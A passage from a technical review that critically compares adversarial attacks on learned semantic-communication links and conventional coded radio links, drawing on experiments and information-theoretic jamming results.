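In a second study from 2022, using MNIST digits, Sagduyu and colleagues attacked both the image and the radio signal. They used the link and classifier they had trained in rounds. This setup falls between a learned link with a separate classifier and a jointly trained system. They ran all the attacks at an SNR of 5 dB with 40 channel uses.

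For the image attack, they computed the FGSM gradient through the encoder, decoder and classifier together. At an attack strength of 0.3, accuracy fell to 0.11, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The mean squared error of the received image was 0.09, which they describe as small. They conclude that the attack threatens the meaning of the data more than its delivery.

The error isn't small, however. It is nearly five times the 0.019 that the same system has at the same SNR without an attack. A receiver that ignored the signal and output the same grey for every pixel of every image would have an error of about 0.095, because MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Moving every pixel by 0.3 on that scale also creates an error of 0.09 before the sensor transmits anything.

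A person might still be able to read the digit, because squared error penalises a faint pattern spread over the whole image as heavily as a missing stroke. Sagduyu and colleagues say only that the received images may look similar to the originals. But the figures don't support the stronger claim that an attacker can change the meaning while the data arrives largely intact.

For the over-the-air attack, they computed the gradient through the decoder and classifier only, and added the perturbation to the received signal. Their curves show that accuracy fell substantially even at low PNR, while Gaussian noise had to be much stronger than the receiver's own noise to have a comparable effect. By the earlier arithmetic, an attacker who follows the gradient when altering the 40 received numbers has an advantage of about √40, or 6.3 times, over random interference. That is still substantial, though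 smaller than the advantage of 28 times from altering the image's 784 pixels.

Finally, they combined an image perturbation of strength 0.1 with an over-the-air perturbation of varying power. The combination reduced accuracy the most, and it lowered the PNR the radio attacker needed to push accuracy below a given level.

To a first approximation, the two perturbations raise the loss by

ΔJ ≈ ε₁ · ‖∇ₓJ‖₁ + ε₂ · ‖∇ᵧJ‖₁

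where x is the image, y is the received signal, ε₁ and ε₂ are the step sizes, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the magnitudes of the gradient entries. The contributions simply add. But a decision flips only when the total passes some threshold. Suppose that the loss must rise by 10 units before the classifier changes its answer, and that each perturbation contributes 6. Either one alone does nothing visible, and the two together succeed. Sagduyu and colleagues observe that the image attack amplifies the radio attack, and this threshold effect could explain the observation without any special interaction between the two.

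Two small perturbation budgets can therefore have the same effect as one large one. This may make the attack harder to detect, because an operator who checks the camera and the antenna separately may find nothing suspicious at either. The image perturbation also uses none of the attacker's radio power. However, the attacker has to get something in front of the camera, be within radio range of the receiver, and coordinate the two perturbations for the same image. The combined attack in the experiment also has a larger total budget than the radio attack alone, so a larger effect is expected.

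A camera with a conventional link also has two entry points, but its error correction removes a weak radio perturbation before it can add to the camera perturbation, as it can in a learned link. This may be one way a learned link could be more vulnerable. It would be easy to test, but the MNIST study doesn't include a conventional link.

Sagduyu and colleagues later repeated the image attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an encoder that reduces each image from 3,072 numbers to 20. At an SNR of 10 dB, accuracy dropped quickly as the attacker's power rose, while Gaussian noise, again used as the control, had little effect until its power was very high.

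### Attackers who know less

The attackers in those three studies all know the input before they perturb it. This is a problem for a radio attack, because the signal has passed by the time an attacker has recorded it and computed a gradient. In *ROME*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to earlier work and design an attack that avoids the problem. The system they attack connects an image encoder to a classifier through a noisy channel and never reconstructs the image, so it is a jointly trained system in the full sense.

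Their attacker knows the model and the statistics of the channels, but not the signal being sent or the exact state of the attacker's own channel. In place of one perturbation for one signal, the attacker trains a neural network A that produces perturbations which work on average:

maximise over α: E[ L( G(y′ + h′·A(z; α)), c ) ], subject to ‖A(z; α)‖ ≤ ε

Here α stands for the parameters of A, G is the victim's classifier, L is its loss and c is the correct label. The attacker uses a copy of the model to simulate received signals y′, and draws channels h′ from the known statistics. The random vector z makes the perturbation different each time, because a receiver can estimate a fixed perturbation and subtract it.

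Zhou and colleagues also address a weakness of earlier generators, which work best at the power used in training. Those generators applied the power limit only by scaling their final output, so the network never learned to adapt to more or less power. The new generator takes the limit as an input and can adjust its output to it.

An attacker can also succeed without access to the victim's model. *Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains its perturbation generator against surrogate systems that the attacker builds for images, video, speech and text. The attacker doesn't know which kind of data the victim is sending, how the transmitter maps it to symbols, or how it spreads those symbols over frequencies, so *Magmaw* varies all three during training. It also adds random time shifts and phase rotations so that the perturbation still works when the attacker's radio isn't synchronized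 with the victim's.

Chang and colleagues transmitted the perturbations with software-defined radios, at 1% to 10% of the signal's power (a PSR of −20 to −10 dB). The PSNR of received images fell by up to 8.04 dB, a more than sixfold increase in squared error. The attack succeeded up to 91.2% of the time against tasks such as recognising an activity in a video.

This attacker is by far the most realistic in the group, so the result is a stronger sign of practical danger than the FGSM figures. But it is weak evidence against joint training, because the links that Chang and colleagues attacked reproduce the data, and other models then classify the output. The attack succeeded against a learned link followed by a separate classifier, one of the designs that people who warn about joint training implicitly treat as safer.

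Kang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Semantic Communication in Vehicular Metaverses*, get round the missing model by asking it questions. In their scenario, roadside servers collect images of traffic signs and send extracted features to passing cars, which do the final classification. To let each car train its own classifier, the servers offer an interface that accepts an image and returns its features. An attacker can use the interface too:

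- submit a genuine image together with slightly altered copies;
- measure how far the features of each copy have moved from those of the original;
- adjust the copies to increase that distance, and repeat.

The attacker then poses as a supplier of road images and sends the altered ones to the server. In simulation, the attack reduced the accuracy of traffic-sign recognition by 40%, while random alterations reduced it only slightly. The attacker did not need to know the encoder's parameters, the car's classifier or the radio channel.

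The interface is an unusually clear example of a larger attack surface. It exists because one party runs the encoder and another trains the classifier, and a system that only delivered images would not need it. However, it results from how Kang and colleagues organise training, and a manufacturer that trained both the encoder and the classifier before sale could leave it out.

### Stronger attacks on larger systems

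By 2026 researchers had moved on from FGSM and handwritten digits. They now usually attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, pulls the perturbation back inside its limit. The models they attack are usually larger too. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* uses the CIFAR-100 photographs and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

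Its main image attack runs PGD for 20 steps and changes each pixel by at most 8/255, which is about 3% of the brightness range and roughly a tenth of the MNIST perturbation. Even so, the undefended system was up to about 38 percentage points less accurate than the defended one under the same attack. The comparison also includes a black-box method, natural evolution strategies, which estimates the gradient from the scores the system returns. Over the air, a waveform optimised for the channel generally did more harm than random jamming.

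*Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the transceiver, the classifier, the image and the current state of the channel. Under the strongest over-the-air attack, an undefended system's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 0.19, compared with 0.01 for guessing. The paper gives the attacker's power as −5 dB relative to 0.5 watts. The undefended system transmits at 1 watt, so the attacker has about 16% of its power, or −8 dB. The attack therefore needs less power, relative to the system's, than the −5 dB figure suggests.

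They also describe a combined attack, in which the attacker alternates between improving the image perturbation and the radio perturbation. They don't report separate measurements for it, so the 2022 MNIST study remains the only one of these studies with results for both entry points at once.

In both 2026 studies, the classifier stays frozen while the link trains. The table shows how the victims differ and what each attacker knows.

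| Study | Place of attack | Model | Input or signal | Attacker's channel | Victim's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagduyu and colleagues, spectrum sensing | Sensor input | Known | Known | Not modelled | Trained with the link |
| Sagduyu and colleagues, MNIST | Image, received signal | Known | Known | Not modelled | Trained in turns with the link |
| Sagduyu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Image | Known | Known | Not needed | Trained with the link |
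| Kang and colleagues | Image | Queries only | Known | Not needed | Trained with the link |
| Chang and colleagues | Received signal | Surrogates only | Unknown | Unknown | Separate |
| Zhou and colleagues | Received signal | Known | Unknown | Statistics only | Trained with the link |
| *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* | Image, received signal | Known, except for the query attack | Image known | Known | Frozen |
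| Fallahreyhani and colleagues | Image, received signal | Known | Known | Known | Frozen |

The accuracies in these studies can't be ranked against one another because the studies use different numbers of labels and different attack budgets. An accuracy of 0.27 is worse than guessing when there are two labels, but 0.19 is nineteen times better than guessing when there are a hundred. Some budgets limit the change to a pixel, and others limit power relative to the noise, the signal or a fixed reference. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call for evaluation protocols that cover both task performance and the constraints of the radio link.

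Joint training changes the attack surface most at the received signal, which is also where these experiments provide the least evidence. Five of the eight studies attack this signal, but only Zhou and colleagues do so in a system whose classifier and link are trained as one network. In the other four, the classifier is separate from the link, frozen, or trained in turns with it.

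## Head-to-head comparisons under hostile interference

In 2019, Sadeghi and Larsson attacked the received signal in a learned link and a conventional link, and found that the conventional link made fewer errors. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues also attacked the received signal in both kinds of link, and found that breaking the learned link took 14 to 16 times as much power as breaking the conventional one. But Sadeghi and Larsson never adapted their attack to the conventional link, and Zhang and colleagues counted a kind of failure that comes abruptly in one link and gradually in the other.

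### A Hamming code under a borrowed attack

Sadeghi and Larsson compared a jointly trained link with a conventional one. Both are very small, sending four bits in seven channel uses. The conventional link uses BPSK and a Hamming (7,4) code, and its receiver picks the codeword closest to the received signal. Without an attacker, the two links make about the same number of block errors, or messages decoded incorrectly.

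They computed the perturbation on a substitute autoencoder with a different architecture. Because their attacker can't synchronize the perturbation with the signal, they generated many perturbations that work for any message, kept the ones that still did damage after a random time shift, and extracted the main direction they shared. They then added this perturbation to both links at a PSR of −6 dB, with Gaussian jamming of the same power as a control.

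The perturbation damaged the learned link more than jamming did, but the two did about equal damage to the Hamming link. The Hamming link had fewer errors than the learned link under both types of interference.

The perturbation acted like noise against the Hamming code, which is unsurprising because it was computed for a neural network. Even between neural networks, an attack can be much weaker against a network it wasn't computed for. In *Robust Semantic Communications with Masked VQ-VAE Enabled Codebook*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked a transformer-based image classifier. Perturbations computed for the transformer itself cut its accuracy to 9.5%, about the level of guessing among ten classes, while perturbations computed for a different kind of network left it at 75.3%. The attack on the learned link in the 2019 experiment was also computed for a different network, but that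 network was another autoencoder trained for the same task.

At −6 dB, even an attack tailored to the Hamming link could not cause a decoding error without help from noise. If the seven coded bits are written as +1 or −1, the signal has an energy of 7. The closest codewords differ in three bits, so the boundary between them is √3 from each, and a perturbation needs an energy of 3 to reach it. At −6 dB relative to the signal, the attacker has an energy of only 1.75. Even an attacker who knew the message could move the signal only about three quarters of the way to the boundary.

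An attacker who doesn't know the message also has to guess which direction to push each bit. Any three bits of this code take all eight combinations of signs equally often, so a fixed perturbation aimed at three bits opposes all three in only one message out of eight. A tailored attack might well have been more effective than the borrowed one, but the structure of the code would have limited it.

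The Hamming link also did better in the control, which used Gaussian jamming. That jamming is just more noise, so two links with the same error rate at every noise level should do about equally well under it. The learned link spreads its message over 14 numbers (two per channel use), while the Hamming link's BPSK uses only seven. Sadeghi and Larsson don't say how they applied a 14-number perturbation to BPSK, but this difference doesn't obviously explain the result. If the jammer spreads its power over all 14 numbers, each number that either receiver uses gets the same extra noise, and if it concentrates on the seven that BPSK uses, the Hamming link should do worse. Some of the Hamming link's advantage may therefore be unrelated to crafted perturbations.

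Sadeghi and Larsson have much firmer evidence that the learned link is fragile. They saw the same trend in ten models with different weights, and later work has strengthened the attack.

### An evolved attack on the same kind of link

*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, November 2026) replaced most of the gradient calculation with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 100 candidate perturbations, most of them random and a few computed from gradients. It adds each candidate to the signals for all possible messages, counts how many messages the receiver gets wrong, and combines and mutates the best candidates for up to 250 generations.

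An attacker with full knowledge of the receiver did far more harm with an evolved perturbation than a jammer did. With four bits sent in seven channel uses and a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −2 dB, the perturbation caused block errors about 20% of the time at moderate noise levels, compared with about 0.9% for jamming.

To model an attacker without access to the target, Ho and colleagues evolved perturbations against as many as 14 substitute autoencoders at once and extracted the common direction, much as Sadeghi and Larsson had done in 2019. At an SNR per bit of 5 dB, the two attacks caused almost identical error rates (9.67% and 9.64%), but at 15 dB the evolved attack caused an error rate of 1.19%, compared with 0.58% for the older one. The 2019 experiment therefore probably underestimated the learned link's weakness mainly in good channel conditions.

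Ho and colleagues also computed a perturbation on one autoencoder and applied it to four others. At an SNR per bit of 4 dB and a PSR of −6 dB, the block error rate rose from about 2.5% to 7.4–8.0% on three networks of a similar type, and from 2.4% to 8.7% on a convolutional network. The attacks still raised the error rate when the simulations included fading, timing errors and frequency offsets, though by less when the path between transmitter and receiver was very lossy.

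None of these experiments includes a conventional link, so they can't show whether the learned link is weaker than a conventional one. The genetic search is well suited to testing this, though. It needs only a count of decoding errors, not a gradient, so it could run against a Hamming decoder unchanged, except for the few starting candidates that come from gradients.

### An attack built for each link

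Zhang and colleagues removed the main flaw of the 2019 comparison by designing a separate attack for each link. In their first task, DeepJSCC and a conventional link (BPG with an LDPC code) each send CIFAR-10 images over 768 channel uses. The attacker sees the received signal in both cases, and Zhang and colleagues measure the least power the attacker needs to reduce the image's PSNR to 15 dB.

The attack on DeepJSCC takes small steps in the direction that increases the image error fastest and stops at the target. An LDPC decoder has no such gradient, so Zhang and colleagues attack the receiver's confidence in each bit by pushing each symbol towards the point where that confidence is lowest. Before the attack, they rank the coded bits by how much damage an error in each is likely to spread, using features such as short loops in the code's parity checks, and give the top-ranked bits ten times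 the weight.

Each attack was checked against an alternative. A reinforcement-learning attack on the conventional link needed about three times as much power as the attack based on the code's structure. An attack adapted from image classification also needed more power against DeepJSCC than the attack that used gradient steps.

The second task is channel feedback. A phone measures how signals from a base station's 32 antennas reach it and reports the measurements so the base station can aim its beams. After a standard transformation, the report is a grid of 1,024 values. The conventional link keeps the 256 largest, rounds each to eight bits and adds an LDPC code. DeepJSCC sends the whole grid in 256 symbols. The attacker succeeds when the squared error reaches 2.5% of the energy of the true values (−16 dB).

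| Task | SNR | Power needed against conventional link | Power needed against DeepJSCC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 12 dB | 0.0075 (−21.2 dB) | 0.11 (−9.6 dB) | about 14 (11.7 dB) |
| Channel feedback | 10 dB | 0.031 (−15.1 dB) | 0.5 (−3.0 dB) | about 16 (12.1 dB) |

The decibel figures for each link assume that the attack powers are per channel use, with the signal's power set to 1. However, Zhang and colleagues define attack power as the total energy of the perturbation, and give the signal a total energy equal to the number of channel uses. Under that definition, the image attack on the conventional link would be 50 dB below the signal and over 6,000 times weaker than the channel noise, which is hard to believe. For images, the ratios between the two links are the same under either definition, because both links use 768 symbols.

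If the figures are per channel use, the attack on the conventional image link has about 12% of the noise's power, while the attack on DeepJSCC has about 1.7 times the noise's power.

### How much of the fourteenfold gap is real?

The 15 dB target is very lenient. A receiver that showed a uniform grey square for every CIFAR-10 image would score about 12 dB, so an image at 15 dB has half the squared error of a grey square. As the attacker adds power, DeepJSCC's image quality falls gradually to 15 dB, while the conventional link's drops abruptly (the cliff effect). If Zhang and colleagues had set the target at 20 or 25 dB, the attacker would have needed less power to break DeepJSCC and almost the same power to break the conventional link, which would have narrowed the gap.

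A lenient target should also change the design of the conventional link. The figure of 0.0075 is for QPSK with a rate-5/6 code, which adds one redundant bit for every five bits of data. An engineer who needed only 15 dB could compress the image much more and use the saved bits for error correction. The comparison tests a conventional link built for good images in ordinary noise. Many real links are like this, but a conventional design could do better against this attacker.

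The feedback task is less open to the first objection, since an error of 2.5% is a fairly strict target, but the two systems use different amounts of bandwidth. Sending 256 values at eight bits each takes 2,048 bits before error correction. With the codes and modulations that Zhang and colleagues list, the conventional link needs between 614 and 2,048 channel uses, compared with 256 for DeepJSCC. If the attack powers are per channel use, the attacker's total energy is 128 units against DeepJSCC and between 19 and 63 against the conventional link. The gap then shrinks from a factor of 16 to between 2 and 7.

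These power figures all come from the best attack that Zhang and colleagues found, and a better one could need less power against either link. The image result has some margin for this, because even the weaker attack on the conventional link, which used reinforcement learning, needed only a fifth of the power that DeepJSCC withstood.

The largest doubt is about classification, because the receiver doesn't produce a label in either task and an attacker can change a label without ruining the image. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* notes that high pixel fidelity doesn't necessarily preserve the information that distinguishes classes. The image attacks in that study change each pixel by at most 8/255, which leaves a PSNR of at least 30 dB. At 15 dB, the squared error is about 32 times as large as at 30 dB.

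Suppose that the image error grows in proportion to the attacker's power, and that an attacker on the channel could steer the error into a pattern that fools a classifier. Flipping the label might then take about 1/32 of the power in the table, or 0.0034. That is less than half of what it took to break the conventional link, so the ranking would reverse. The estimate is crude because the attacker controls 768 received numbers rather than the pixels, and the decoder may be unable to produce the required pattern. But it shows that a fourteenfold advantage in reconstruction is weak evidence of an advantage in classification.

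The two links also fail in different ways that attack power doesn't measure. An LDPC decoder that can't satisfy its parity checks reports a failure, so the receiver can request the data again. A neural receiver has no comparable check unless its designers add one. An attacker who wants a radar signal classified as something harmless gains much more from an undetected error than from a detected one.

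### What the attacker can see

The attack in the 2019 experiment had a power of −6 dB relative to the signal. If that ratio is per channel use, it is 33 times the ratio that broke Zhang and colleagues' conventional image link and more than twice the ratio that broke DeepJSCC. Yet the perturbation affected the Hamming link like ordinary noise. The experiments used different codes and noise levels, but what the attackers knew probably explains more of the difference in results.

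Hamming and LDPC codes are linear, and in practical ones each coded bit is +1 for half of all messages and −1 for the other half. A fixed perturbation that pushes a bit towards an error in one message therefore strengthens the same bit in another. An attacker who can't see the message can't avoid this symmetry. Training doesn't guarantee this symmetry in a neural receiver, and experiments by Sadeghi and Larsson and by Ho and colleagues show that a single perturbation can do more harm than noise across all messages.

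An attacker who sees the received signal can defeat this protection. In QPSK with a power of 1, each bit has an amplitude of 0.71, and at an SNR of 12 dB the noise on it has a standard deviation of 0.18. Flipping an average bit takes an energy of 0.5. But noise has already pushed about 2% of the bits at least two standard deviations towards the boundary, and flipping one of those takes 0.12 or less. Flipping all of the roughly 35 such bits in a block of 768 symbols takes around 0.006 per channel use. That is close to the 0.0075 that Zhang and colleagues report, although defeating their code may take a different number of flips.

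An all-knowing attacker is the worst case for both links, but seeing the noise probably helps the attacker less against DeepJSCC than against the conventional link. If noisy training makes DeepJSCC's decoder smooth, as Zhang and colleagues argue, the most harmful direction for the interference shouldn't change much from one noise sample to the next, so an attacker who had to guess the noise could do almost as much damage.

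Conventional links may therefore be more robust than DeepJSCC against attackers who can't see the signal, but less robust against those who can. This is a guess based on two experiments that differ in almost everything else, including code length and whether the receiver recovers a message or a picture. It would be easy to test by running a blind attack on the links in the 2026 study.

The blind attacker is more realistic. *DeepGuard* (2025) points out that real attackers also can't tell how much power their perturbation needs without knowing how strong the legitimate signal is at the receiver. Both head-to-head studies avoid this problem by setting or measuring the attack power at the receiver. However, the links that Zhang and colleagues attacked are much closer to practical ones than a seven-symbol Hamming block is.

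### Comparisons that measure classification

In *Robust Semantic Communications Against Semantic Noise*, the first version of their study, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compare the classification accuracy of joint and conventional designs. The joint system divides a CIFAR-10 image into 196 patches and discards half of them. It replaces the features of each remaining patch with the nearest of 256 stored vectors and transmits only the vector's eight-bit index. The conventional system sends the image with JPEG, a rate-1/2 LDPC code and 16-QAM, and a vision transformer classifies the received image. The researchers perturb the image before transmission with five steps of iterated FGSM, and they train both systems on attacked images.

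The joint system was more accurate under attack, especially at low SNR. But the conventional link fails at low SNR even without an attacker. A rate-1/2 code with 16-QAM carries two bits per channel use. By Shannon's formula, a Gaussian channel can't support that rate below an SNR of 4.8 dB, and the tests went down to −6 dB. An engineer would switch to a slower, more robust modulation long before the SNR fell that low. The low-SNR comparison therefore shows the conventional link's abrupt failure below a threshold SNR, known as the cliff effect, rather than its sensitivity to attack.

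The conventional system also sends more data than the original images contain. Hu and colleagues give the average JPEG file as 5,108 bytes, which becomes 20,432 symbols per image, compared with 196 for the joint system. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 bytes. The JPEG files are larger because the system works with enlarged copies of the images. Much of the hundredfold saving in bandwidth therefore comes from the choice of baseline, though the joint system would still use far less bandwidth than sending the raw pixels.

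The longer paper from June 2022 adds better controls. Hu and colleagues test a plain joint system and the conventional system, each with and without adversarial training, so the undefended designs can be compared. Their full system, which adds a module that suppresses features unrelated to the task, was the most accurate under the image attack. The plain joint system also clearly outperformed the conventional one at low SNR, which they again attribute to a high rate of bit errors on the conventional link. The bandwidth is even less equal here, at 53,760 symbols to 196.

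These results are evidence against the idea that a jointly trained classifier must be more fragile than a separated one. They are only weak evidence that it is more robust, because the best joint system has several defences and the conventional one has at most adversarial training. The main attack also alters the image before transmission, so it tests the encoder and classifier more than the transmission method.

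Hu and colleagues also tried an over-the-air attack. The attacker added one perturbation, computed for many images, at the receiver without seeing the image or the state of the channel. This attack reduced accuracy less than the image attack did, and adversarial training made little difference. They conclude that their learned system resists the over-the-air attack better than the plain joint system, which is also learned.

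| Study | Task | Conventional baseline | Attacker | Measure | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Larsson | Deliver four bits | BPSK, Hamming (7,4) | Borrowed perturbation; can't see the message | Block errors at a PSR of −6 dB | Conventional |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reconstruct images | BPG, LDPC | Tailored to each link; sees the received signal | Power needed to reach a PSNR of 15 dB | DeepJSCC |
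| Zhang and colleagues | Reconstruct channel measurements | Quantised values, LDPC | Tailored to each link; sees the received signal | Power needed to reach an error of 2.5% | DeepJSCC |
| Ho and colleagues | Deliver short messages | None | Evolved perturbation; can't see the message | Block errors | No comparison |
| Hu and colleagues, February 2022 | Classify images | JPEG, LDPC, vision transformer | Perturbs the image | Accuracy | Joint, with defences |
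| Hu and colleagues, June 2022 | Classify images | JPEG, LDPC, vision transformer | Perturbs the image | Accuracy | Joint, with defences |

Recent work on classification tends to leave out the conventional link. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* gives every system the same bandwidth, attack limits and classifier, which makes it a much cleaner experiment than those of 2022, but all four systems it compares are versions of DeepJSCC. The same protocol would work if a modern codec and a strong channel code replaced one of them, provided that the attacker had a method suited to breaking that code.

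## Theory: what mathematics says about joint and separated designs under attack

Each head-to-head experiment tests a few links under a few attacks, and a different codec or a cleverer attacker could change the ranking. A theorem could cover every codec and attacker. Alongside their 2026 measurements, Zhang, Shao and colleagues give a condition under which, they claim, a learned link provably withstands more attack power than a conventional one, but the condition can't establish that. An older theory of jamming is more informative, and it gives little reason to think that either design is inherently weaker.

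### How a smooth decoder limits the attacker

Let g be the decoder, which turns N received numbers into a reconstruction of the source, and let distortion mean total squared error. The decoder is Lipschitz continuous with constant G if

‖g(r) − g(r′)‖ ≤ G · ‖r − r′‖

for any two received signals r and r′, where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. If G is 2, a change of length 1 in the signal never changes the output by more than 2.

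An attacker who adds s to the signal therefore moves the output by at most G‖s‖. The error under attack is at most the error without the attack plus this movement. Averaged over many transmissions, this gives

√D₁ ≤ √D₀ + G√ρ

where D₀ and D₁ are the average distortion without and with the attack, and ρ is the attack's average energy. To push the distortion up to a target D*, the attacker needs

ρ ≥ (√D* − √D₀)² / G²

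Zhang, Shao and colleagues reach the same inequality by a longer route, using a linear approximation of the decoder.

Next they replace D₀ with a quantity that depends on the noise. Noise of variance σ² on each of N numbers has an average energy of Nσ², and a decoder with constant G can magnify that to at most Nσ²G². Substituting this for D₀ gives their bound for the learned link:

ρ ≥ (√D*/G − √(Nσ²))²

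The smaller G is, the more power the attacker needs. They argue that training in noise forces G to be small, because a decoder that magnified noise would have high distortion, and that this training therefore also gives a learned link some robustness.

The substitution leaves out the error from compression. A link that compresses 3,072 colour values into 768 symbols can't reproduce the image exactly even on a noiseless channel, but the proof in the paper's appendix drops this term. For example, a decoder that shows the same grey square whatever it receives has a G of zero, so the formula implies that it has no distortion and can withstand infinite attack power. Its actual distortion equals the variance of the images, even without an attack.

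Low distortion doesn't force G to be small either. The inequality D₀ ≤ Nσ²G² means only that a small G limits the distortion from noise. Noise spreads its energy over all directions, so the distortion it causes depends on the decoder's average steepness, while G is the steepness in the worst direction at the worst point.

Two decoders that each receive 768 numbers can magnify random noise by the same total amount but differ in how much energy an attacker needs. Suppose the first has a steepness of 1 in every direction, while the second has a steepness of √768, about 28, in one direction and zero in the others. An attacker who finds the steep direction in the second decoder can do the same damage as in the first with 1/768 of the energy. Training in noise may well avoid such directions in practice, but only measurements can show whether it does.

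### A limit that applies to every link

For the conventional link, Zhang, Shao and colleagues need an upper bound, an attack power that is certainly enough. They take an attacker who simply adds Gaussian noise, since any better attack needs less power. With that noise present, N channel uses can carry at most

C = (N/2) · log(1 + ηNσ² / (Nσ² + ρ))

bits, where η is the SNR before the attack. Describing M source numbers to within a total squared error of D* takes at least (M/2) · log(MΘ/D*) bits. Here Θ is the entropy power of the source, which is the variance of a Gaussian variable that would be equally unpredictable. For independent Gaussian numbers it equals their variance, and for anything more predictable it is lower.

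Once the attacker's noise pushes the capacity below the number of bits required, the link must miss its target. This happens when ρ exceeds

B = ηNσ² / ((MΘ/D*)^(M/N) − 1) − Nσ²

so the power needed to break the conventional link is at most B. They conclude that the learned link is at least as robust whenever its own lower bound is B or more.

But the derivation of B applies to any link, conventional or not, because it uses only Shannon's converse, the half of his theorem that establishes what no scheme can achieve. Gündüz and colleagues define the best achievable rate, C/R(D), as a limit over all joint schemes, including those that never produce bits. DeepJSCC has to get the same information through the same channel, so Gaussian noise of power B pushes it past the target too.

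The power needed to break DeepJSCC is therefore also at most B. A valid lower bound on that power can't exceed B, so where both bounds are valid, the condition can hold only if they are equal. It can never show that the learned link is strictly more robust. Zhang, Shao and colleagues don't consider this objection.

### The bounds in the simplest case

In a small example that isn't from the paper, the source is a single Gaussian number with variance 1. The transmitter sends it directly as a symbol with power 1, the channel adds noise with variance 0.01, and the decoder multiplies what it receives by G. With a target distortion of 0.5, B is 1/(2 − 1) − 0.01 = 0.99.

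| G | Distortion without an attack | Minimum attack power by the formula | Power needed by Gaussian noise | Power needed by an attacker who knows the source and the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

A G of 0.99 gives the least distortion in this noise. The formula is almost exact at that value, but 0.38 is far below 0.99, so the condition fails and the theorem gives no ranking. Lowering G to 0.90 helps slightly, which fits the intuition that smoothness protects against attacks.

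With G at 0.50, the formula fails because it omits an error term. This decoder shrinks its output so much that it uses up half the permitted distortion before anyone attacks. The condition appears to hold, because 1.73 is greater than 0.99, but Gaussian noise with a power of 0.99 is enough to reach the distortion limit, and an informed attacker needs a power of only 0.17.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues also misread the cases in which B is negative. When D* is very small, they take a negative B to mean that the conventional link can't reach the target even without an attacker, while DeepJSCC can. The converse implies that no link can reach the target in these cases, including DeepJSCC.

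B is also negative when D* is greater than MΘ, and they again conclude that the conventional link can't reach the target. But for a Gaussian source, the link always reaches it, because the permitted error is larger than the variance. The receiver can output the mean without receiving anything, and no attacker can prevent that. For more predictable sources, the formula for the required bits gives zero or less in this range, so it doesn't show that any transmission is needed.

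The image experiment falls in this range. Good lossless compressors store CIFAR-10 images in about three bits per colour value instead of eight, which puts the entropy power near 0.00006 if values run from 0 to 1. The 15 dB target permits a squared error of about 0.03 per value, over 500 times the entropy power. The theorem therefore can't explain the measured fourteenfold gap, but that isn't evidence against the measurement.

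B is still useful as a limit on all designs. Suppose the SNR is 20 dB and the target distortion is half the entropy power. With one channel use per source number, B is 99 times the power of the channel's noise. With one channel use for every four source numbers, it falls to 5.7 times. This loss of robustness comes from saving bandwidth, not from joint training. It applies equally to DeepJSCC, although Zhang, Shao and colleagues present it as a weakness of conventional systems that compress heavily.

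### Jammers who can't see the signal

Information theorists have studied deliberate interference for decades using a model called the arbitrarily varying channel. The receiver gets y = x + s + w, where x is the transmitted codeword, w is noise of variance σ², and s is a signal the jammer chooses. The average power of x is at most Γ and that of s is at most Λ. The capacity is the highest rate at which a code can work reliably whatever s the jammer chooses within that limit.

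Csiszár and Narayan (1989), in *Capacity of the Gaussian Arbitrarily Varying Channel*, solved the case of a jammer who knows the code but can't see the codeword. If the transmitter and receiver share no secret, the capacity is

½ log(1 + Γ / (Λ + σ²)) if Λ < Γ, and 0 otherwise

The formula is the ordinary capacity formula with the jammer's power added to the noise power. With a good code and long blocks, a weaker, blind jammer therefore does no more harm than noise of the same power, however cleverly it designs the interference.

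*Relaxing the Gaussian AVC* (Sarwate and Gastpar, 2012) explains the sudden drop to zero. A jammer with as much power as the transmitter can imitate it by sending another codeword from the same code. The receiver gets the sum of the two codewords and can't tell which one the transmitter sent.

A small shared secret prevents this. In Sarwate and Gastpar's construction, the transmitter applies one of K secret rotations to its codeword and the receiver reverses it. The reversal also rotates the jammer's signal, which ends up pointing in an unpredictable direction, much like noise. K has to grow only slightly faster than the block length. For a block of 1,000 numbers, choosing among a million rotations takes 20 secret bits. Engineers could rotate the output of a neural encoder in the same way.

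The LDPC link, which uses QPSK and a rate-5/6 code, carries 1.67 bits per channel use. By the capacity formula, at an SNR of 12 dB, a blind jammer would need about 40% of the signal's power to bring an ideal link down to that rate. The attack that broke the real link used 0.75% of the signal's power, if the published figures are per channel use.

Part of this fiftyfold gap comes from using a practical code instead of an ideal one, and much of the rest probably comes from the attacker's view of the received signal. Neither results from designing compression and error correction separately.

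The theorem shows that codes this good exist for long blocks, but training on random noise doesn't necessarily find them. The small learned links that Sadeghi and Larsson attacked also use fixed codes, with sixteen codewords each, and a blind perturbation hurt them more than noise did.

### Jammers who can

A jammer who sees the signal can do more damage. *Quadratically Constrained Myopic Adversarial Channels* (Zhang, Vatedka and colleagues, 2018) collects the known results and extends them to jammers who see a noisy copy of the signal. The jammer may examine the whole block before choosing the interference, and the receiver faces no other noise. The table gives the capacity from the paper's formulas, in bits per transmitted number.

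| Jammer's power relative to the signal | Blind, no shared secret | Blind, shared secret | Sees the signal exactly, no shared secret | Sees the signal exactly, shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.73 | 1.73 | between 0.74 and 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 60% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

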